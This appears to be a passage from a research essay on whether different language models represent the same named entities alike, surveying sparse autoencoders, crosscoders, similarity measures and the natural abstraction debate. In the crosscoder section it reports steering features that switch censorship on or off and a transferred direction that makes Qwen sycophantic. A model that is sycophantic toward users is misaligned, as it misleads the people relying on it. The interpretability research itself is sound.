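| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Among these categories, only countries are named entities. "People and roles" covers words like "king" rather than particular people. Shuffling countries only among countries is the right way to check that the models match on individual countries and not just on the category. The Pythia models pass this test easily. The Gemma models narrowly fail, since a score as high as theirs would occur by chance 7% of the time. But the Gemma comparison includes only 21 country features, so this isn't good evidence that the two models represent countries differently.

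The method would be hard to extend to less famous entities. Lan and colleagues computed the correlations for these models using 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of text, so a name that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would probably not appear. Even a country might appear only a few times. They also didn't change any features to test whether paired features have the same effects, so the scores describe how the features are arranged more than what they do.

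### Two dictionaries for one model

A larger problem is that even SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the others.

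Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

In the table of four cities, for example, Model B represents Paris as (3, 1). One SAE trained on Model B could have a feature for each city. Another could have features for France, Italy, capitals and non-capital cities, and write Paris as three times the France direction plus the capital direction. Both reconstruct all four cities perfectly, but only the first has a Paris feature. The first needs only one active feature per city, so training for sparsity would favour it here. With thousands of cities and a limited number of features, the second might do better.

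Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs from different starting points, each with about 16,000 features. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. This is more reassuring than the earlier result, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller, since Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

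Individually, the unstable features matched poorly across SAEs, but together they occupied nearly the same region in each one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time. A feature from the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing, because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane. Two SAEs can therefore contain the same information about a group of entities but divide it into different features.

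More training reduces the unstable share, but in GPT-2 it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE, 2% of the features strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. By then, the SAE reconstructed hidden states about as well as the fully trained one did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two SAEs have found the same features.

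### The models or the tool?

To learn whether a mismatch comes from the models, we need to know how well two SAEs for one model match by the same measure. Suppose two SAEs for Llama matched on only 30% of their features. A 25% match between Llama and Qwen would then mean that most of the features that could have matched did. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with different starting points on Pythia-70M, and the average SVCCA for the same layer was only 0.376, lower than the 0.70 they found for two different Gemma models. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they trained the Pythia SAEs on relatively little text, but the quality of the SAEs can evidently matter more than whether the models are the same.

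This problem is probably worst for named entities. Paulo and Belrose found that the features active least often were the least likely to be shared. In GPT-2, features that weren't shared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for shared ones. A rate of 0.18% is about one token in 550, and hardly any name is that common. If one model's SAE has a feature for a minor politician and another's doesn't, the difference most likely comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

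A match is more informative than a mismatch, but only if the text alone couldn't have produced it. Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for a trained Pythia model with SAEs for a version with random parameters, and found little similarity. Comparing two untrained models would have been a better control, since Usama and Chang found that untrained models can agree with each other more than trained ones do.

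The known-entity features in Gemma and Llama avoid the difficulty with rare names, because each is active on many names and the same search found one in both models. But familiarity affected refusal differently in the two models.

### One dictionary for two models

Another approach avoids matching two dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models. A crosscoder reads the hidden states of models A and B on the same text. It computes one activation $a_i$ for each feature from both states together, but gives the feature a separate writing direction in each model:

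$$h^A \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i^A, \qquad h^B \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i^B.$$

(The formula leaves out constants.) Researchers then compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 1/2 suggests that both models have the feature, while a value near 1 or 0 suggests that only one does.

This standard method tends to make features look shared, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the method overestimates what two models have in common when their activations differ substantially. Some features the method classed as shared had exactly opposite directions in the two models, although this could also happen if one model's vectors are a rotated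 version of the other's.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the crosscoder design by reserving some features for each model and preventing them from writing to the other. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the features reserved. They chose the 5% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how much the models differ. In tests with invented concepts, the new design found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false alarms.

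Qwen's reserved features included one that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and changing the Qwen feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on or off. These features affect the models' attitudes towards the party and the country, so they aren't evidence that only Qwen can identify the party or that only Llama can identify the United States.

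To check whether reserved features were exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then amplified the feature in one model and its translation in the other, and had Claude rate how similar the resulting answers were. Most of the reserved features they tested had very different effects after translation. Among the features that looked most exclusive in an ordinary crosscoder, many more had nearly identical effects in both models and so weren't exclusive.

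They also tested whether the shared features have similar effects in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen. Adding the translated direction to Qwen made it sycophantic in a very similar way. This result is better evidence of a common function than a correlation between activations, but it concerns a behaviour rather than an entity. The same test with a direction for Paris would be very informative, especially if it changed Qwen's answers about Paris but not about Lyon.

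A shared Paris feature in a crosscoder would not be enough to show that two models represent Paris alike, because the models jointly determine whether the feature is active. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that a crosscoder creates a common code by adding together what it reads from each model. A feature could therefore become active because of Llama's hidden state alone and still help to reconstruct Qwen's, since both models are reading the same text about Paris. They found that the part of a crosscoder that reads one model generally can't translate between the models on its own. They also found that successful translation between two models doesn't reliably mean that individual concepts match one to one.

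### Parts and arrangement

The evidence that models share parts for particular entities is weaker than the evidence that they arrange entities similarly. Sakata and colleagues found clear similarity in arrangement among Llama and Mistral models, though much of it may reflect the kinds of entities rather than the particular ones. The most direct studies of parts found a few working neurons in some models and many in another, but did not test whether the neurons correspond across models.

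Some of this difference is expected, because matching parts is a stricter standard. If every MLP neuron in one model had an exact counterpart in another, the distances between entities in those activations would have to match too. But the distances can match even when the neurons don't, as the rotated version of Model B showed. RSA also handles rare names better, because it can give every entity on a list equal weight, while correlations over ordinary text and SAEs both give more weight to what is common.

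No study has yet measured both how entities are arranged relative to each other and which entity cells represent them, using the same entities and the same pair of models. Different models are probably more alike in which entities they represent similarly than in which neuron or feature represents each one, but we can't tell how much of this difference would remain with better tools.

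## Does agreement come from the things themselves or from shared text?

Suppose a Llama model and a Qwen model both place Kansas City close to Oklahoma City. The cities themselves may be the reason, since weather reports, road guides and newspapers all describe them in similar terms. But the models may also agree because they were trained on the same web pages, because they have similar architectures, or because both names end in "City". We could tell these explanations apart by varying one factor at a time.

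| Source of the agreement | Texts with no common source | Different architectures | A different name in each model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent traces of the cities | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The same web pages | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Similar architectures | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Similar names | Stays | Stays | Disappears |

Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained model contains nothing about Kansas City. But architecture might explain why two models that have learned the same facts arrange them alike. Usama and Chang found that untrained models can agree a great deal, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports almost no similarity between untrained models on a different measure.

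Shared text is much harder to rule out. The same paper acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections such as Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and that models of this size cannot be completely independent.

### What the words around a name reveal

Gurnee and Tegmark found a map of the world in Llama 2. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well word associations alone could reproduce that map. The test used static word vectors, such as FastText's, which summarise the words each word tends to appear near. The average vector of the words in a place's name predicted the place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. For historical figures, the same method predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama 2-7B scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

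So the words in a name account for roughly half of the variation. Two models that used only those words would match each other much more closely than either matched the real map, because they would make the same errors. For example, both might place Paris, Texas, in France. A comparison of two models should therefore control for distances between static word vectors as well as for spelling.

Barenholtz then used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so the two Parises had different vectors. These vectors reached 0.79 on coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 on year of death, about the same as Llama 2-7B. Barenholtz concludes that we can't tell from a probe's success whether it is reading a model of the world or a record of word associations.

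But R² makes the article vectors look closer to Pythia than they are. The median error was 2,448 km for the article vectors, 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama. R² also depends mostly on getting the country right, since predicting the average position of each place's true country would score 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that could predict the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama's hidden states evidently contain more information about location within countries than the original probe used.

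Word associations can reflect the places themselves. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so people use many of the same words to write about them. But some associations come from the writers. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to words like "purdue" and "ucla". Two models trained on English could agree about longitude partly because of who writes in English. A model trained only on Chinese text couldn't use this clue.

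### A circle of months

The natural abstraction account predicts shared information but not matching arrangements. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for the arrangements. They start from a table of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would produce. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear together, the entry is

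$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in this table. To see what these look like, take the four seasons, and suppose that the entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. It is $a$ for a season with itself, $b$ for neighbouring seasons and $c$ for opposite ones:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} a&b&c&b\\ b&a&b&c\\ c&b&a&b\\ b&c&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

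Multiplying this table by $(1,0,-1,0)$ or $(0,1,0,-1)$ gives the same list multiplied by $a-c$. If $a \ge b > c$, these two lists are the strongest patterns apart from one that treats all four seasons alike. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

Karkada and colleagues found such a circle for the twelve months, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside language models. The American states formed similar map-like patterns in both. Word-embedding models have no attention or MLP blocks, so these arrangements don't depend on the transformer architecture.

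They then deleted every entry for a pair of months from the table. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle (they left out May, presumably because it is also a verb). Other words had preserved the information. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August". In their explanation, word $i$ appears at time of year $t$ with probability

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr),$$

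where $t_i$ is the time of year that suits the word best and $g$ is highest at zero. Words appear independently of one another once we fix $t$, so the time of year satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because we can estimate it from many separate sets of words.

This is good evidence that something outside the text can shape an arrangement through many indirect traces. In Australian texts, "December" should appear near "beach" rather than "ski", but a model trained on them should still arrange the months in the same circle. Two models, one trained on British texts and the other on Australian texts, would then arrange the months alike but link each month to different activities.

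### What do minds need to have in common?

Critics of the natural abstraction account accept that models agree, but deny that this shows the world contains concepts that almost any capable mind would find.

Some attribute the agreement to human data. People took the photographs and wrote the texts that models learn from, and they chose subjects that interested them, mostly things large enough to see and handle. On this view, two web collections are samples of one human record, and a model trained on simulations of quantum particles might have no representation of a chair. Size matters less for named entities, since an entity has a name only if people have already picked it out. But people also select what to write about each entity. Residents of Paris, for example, know a great deal about the city that hardly anyone writes down, and two language models will both lack that information.

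Others compare concepts to animal bodies. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both have to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas with very different bodies. Models may likewise reach the same concept because they have similar data and all have to compress it, and a new architecture or training method could end the agreement. The agreement could also hold only for ordinary inputs. Image classifiers mostly agree with people about photographs, yet a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. If two models' representations of Paris differed only on similarly unusual inputs, tests with ordinary sentences would miss it.

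*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share concepts only when they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In its example, two players of a game see the same grid of 36 black and white squares. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it has a use for the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for making the central squares black and the outer ones white, so it needs "centre" and "rim".

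In the comments, a defender of the account replied that only the environment has to be mostly the same. Different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they eventually developed concepts of both. The defender also said it would count against the account if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge.

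Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model can't settle this dispute. Both learn to predict the next token from much of the same text, so critics and defenders both expect them to agree about Paris. But another comment on the essay suggests why goals may matter less for language models. If the two players shared one grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Similarly, a language model has to predict text by tourists, sewer engineers and tax officials, so it has some use for every distinction that matters to any of these writers.

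### Laws, myths and copied reports

Wentworth argues that the natural abstraction account applies even to laws. People invent laws and could invent different ones, but what the laws are doesn't depend on how an observer chooses to see them. The police, the courts and the public in a country mostly follow the same laws, so an alien could learn them by watching almost any large group of the country's people. To change the laws, the alien would have to change how those people behave. Similarly, car makers could fill the gap between minivans and pickup trucks by building vehicles of every shape in between, but looking at the existing vehicles differently wouldn't close it.

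What people have written about Paris is also a fact about the world, and anyone who reads enough of it will find the same statements repeated. Shared text is therefore compatible with the natural abstraction account, but it can change what the models agree about. For example, many texts say that Napoleon was unusually short. Two models trained on them will both learn that people say this, whether or not it is true.

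The amount of agreement doesn't show whether the texts had independent sources, and copying can even increase it. Take a yes-or-no fact that an original report gets right with probability 0.9. If two models each learn the fact from a different, independent report, they agree with probability

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Suppose two models learn a yes-or-no fact from separate reports, each independently right 90% of the time. When the models agree, they are right about 99% of the time (0.81/0.82). If they instead learn the fact from copies of a single report, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time. So it would be more informative to check whether the models' shared answers are true, and especially whether they make the same mistakes, than to measure agreement alone.

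### Sherlock Holmes

Fictional characters are described in text but don't exist. Many stories, films and articles describe Sherlock Holmes as a detective who lives at 221B Baker Street and works with Dr Watson. Two models trained on enough of these descriptions should agree on Holmes about as closely as they agree on an equally famous real person, so agreement about an entity is not evidence that it exists.

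This doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on how a variable relates to the parts of a system, whatever produced those parts. If the parts are texts, Holmes's address can be as redundant as Scotland Yard's. But the latent for Holmes summarises a body of writing that began with Arthur Conan Doyle, while the latent for Scotland Yard also carries information about a police headquarters.

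But the Holmes example does weaken one argument for the account. Much of the account's appeal comes from the idea that reality makes different minds agree. If any popular story can also make them agree, agreement about Paris is poor evidence that models have found something beyond the text. A defender could reply, correctly, that books and readers are part of reality, as laws are. Still, aliens who had never encountered humans or their writing could discover the Seine but not Holmes.

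Real and fictional entities should also differ when texts conflict. Conan Doyle gave Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in another. A model trained on only the first novel would disagree with a model trained on only the second, and there is no actual wound to check them against. For a real soldier, army records, letters and a doctor's notes would usually describe the same wound, even if the writers had never read one another.

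An experiment that trains two models on separate texts has to make sure the texts also come from separate sources. Texts about Holmes can't be divided into two independent sets, because they all go back to Conan Doyle. For Paris, we could in principle find independent sets, such as the diaries of Chinese travellers and the city's tax registers.

### What is a model's "Paris" about?

Whether a model's "Paris" stands for the city or only for a pattern in text depends partly on how words refer to things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares two theories. According to the first, which is behind the Peano example, a word refers through a chain of use in a community. According to the second, "Paris" refers to the city because the model's arrangement of words is similar enough to the arrangement of things in the world for a simple mapping to pair the two. Søgaard thinks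 that both chains and structure can determine what a word refers to, but that chains are more natural for proper names and structure for words like colour terms.

The theories seem to conflict over who "Holmes" refers to. If some Victorian detective had happened to match everything in the stories, the structural theory would suggest that "Holmes" refers to that person, but the chain theory would not, because Conan Doyle wasn't writing about a real person.

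Søgaard objects that a chain alone is too weak a requirement for reference. A model might learn nothing from its training text except that capital letters often follow full stops. It would still be connected to the people who wrote the text, so its "Paris" would refer to the city as much as a good model's does. The chain theory therefore makes reference nearly automatic for names, so similarity between two models could matter only on the structural theory.

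Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. They rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in someone's brain, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, but the correlations alone fit equally well with it representing "a dog, or a horse in bad light", in which case it is never mistaken.

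A hidden state at the word "Paris" raises the same difficulty, because it correlates with the city, its name and the articles about it. If we took each point in a comparison to stand for a set of articles instead of a city, the distances within each model would stay the same, and so would the RSA score.

Landau and Keren also treat the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues corrected for as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but the two problems seem separate. A statistical correction can remove accidental similarity, but even a perfectly corrected score would not show whether both models represent cities or articles about cities.

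Landau and Keren propose to solve this by looking at the state's function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Some philosophers think that only evolution can give a state the right kind of function, which would exclude language models, but Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's theory, in which learning can do so too. To apply it, researchers would have to trace how later layers use the state at "Paris", as they do in studies of how models retrieve facts.

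This may not be enough, because basic training rewards a model only for predicting text, so one could argue that the state's function is to track what is written about Paris. One possible answer is that the state helps the model predict new texts about Paris largely because those texts and the texts it was trained on both depend on the city. For Holmes, both depend on the same stories instead. Two states could then work in the same way inside a model but be about different sorts of thing, because of what produced the texts.

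### Pictures and other languages

Agreement between models that learned from different material would be better evidence that it comes from the things themselves than agreement between two models trained on the same websites. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* points to comparisons between vision and language models, whose training data overlap very little directly. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Koepke and colleagues also found only coarse agreement between pictures and captions in large collections, which is weak evidence about whether a vision model and a language model would agree about a particular bridge.

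Comparing languages might provide a natural test, since, as Sakata and colleagues note, "Tokyo" and "東京" refer to the same city. They studied only English, however, and leave open whether models arrange entities in the same way in every language.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, came closer to a controlled test. They trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on facts about the births and deaths of invented people. They used two made-up languages whose only shared words were years and the names of people and cities. Some facts appeared in both languages. Others appeared in only one, and the researchers asked the models about those in the other.

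The models answered more than 99% of questions correctly in the language where they had learned the fact. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. Models did well across languages when they developed similar hidden states for the same fact in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this by dividing the similarity between the two languages' versions of a fact by the similarity among versions in one language. This ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

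The models tended to keep the languages separate when the language helped predict the answer, for example because one city appeared mostly in one language. When the researchers evened out these frequencies by adding facts about new events, accuracy across languages improved, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

So a model can learn from two sets of texts about the same people, with the same names in both, and still fail to connect them, which counts against any simple claim that a common subject guarantees a common representation. But each model in this experiment was trained on both languages and could benefit from distinguishing them. With two separate models, each trained on only one language, training would not directly favor either different or similar representations. The researchers also took the hidden states just before the answer, at the end of phrases like "Alice Brown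 was born in", so the states represent a question about a person more than the person.

### Separate texts about the same towns

A more decisive experiment would train two models on separate texts about the same invented world. A program would first create several thousand towns, with positions, rivers, industries and roads. Some towns should resemble one another much more than others do, because if the attributes were independent and random, as in the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, there would be little structure among the towns to compare across the models.

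Two groups of simulated reporters would then describe the towns. Each reporter would make independent mistakes, and neither group would see the other's reports. The groups would use different sentence templates and a different name for every town, river and company. We would train one model on each group's reports, preferably with different architectures, and keep a list of which names refer to the same town. We would then compare how the two models arrange the towns. As a baseline, we would repeat the comparison with towns shuffled only among others of the same sort.

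Several versions of the experiment would separate the explanations:

| Training texts | What agreement about individual towns would show |
|---|---|
| Same towns, separate reporters, different names | Consistent traces are enough |
| Same towns, copies of one set of reports, different names | Traces or copying; shared mistakes would reveal the copying |
| Different towns, same names | Names alone can produce it |
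| Different towns, different names | Architecture or general knowledge of towns can produce it |

We could also vary the number of reports about each town. If the natural abstraction account is right, the models should agree more about a town as the number of independent reports grows. We could address the critics who emphasise goals by training one model to predict the reports and another to plan journeys between the towns.

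Real towns would be a more convincing test but a much harder one. We would have to rename landmarks, people and streets as well as the town, since a mention of the Eiffel Tower would still identify Paris. Dividing texts by language wouldn't make them independent, because newspapers translate one another and print the same agency reports. We would also have to train both models from scratch, since any existing model has already been trained on text about real towns. Obscure towns would be harder to identify from such details, but few have enough independent descriptions for the account to predict anything.

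Before comparing how the two models arrange the towns, we should use probes and questions to check whether both contain the same facts about each town. If they do but arrange the towns differently, that would be evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis but not against the natural abstraction account.
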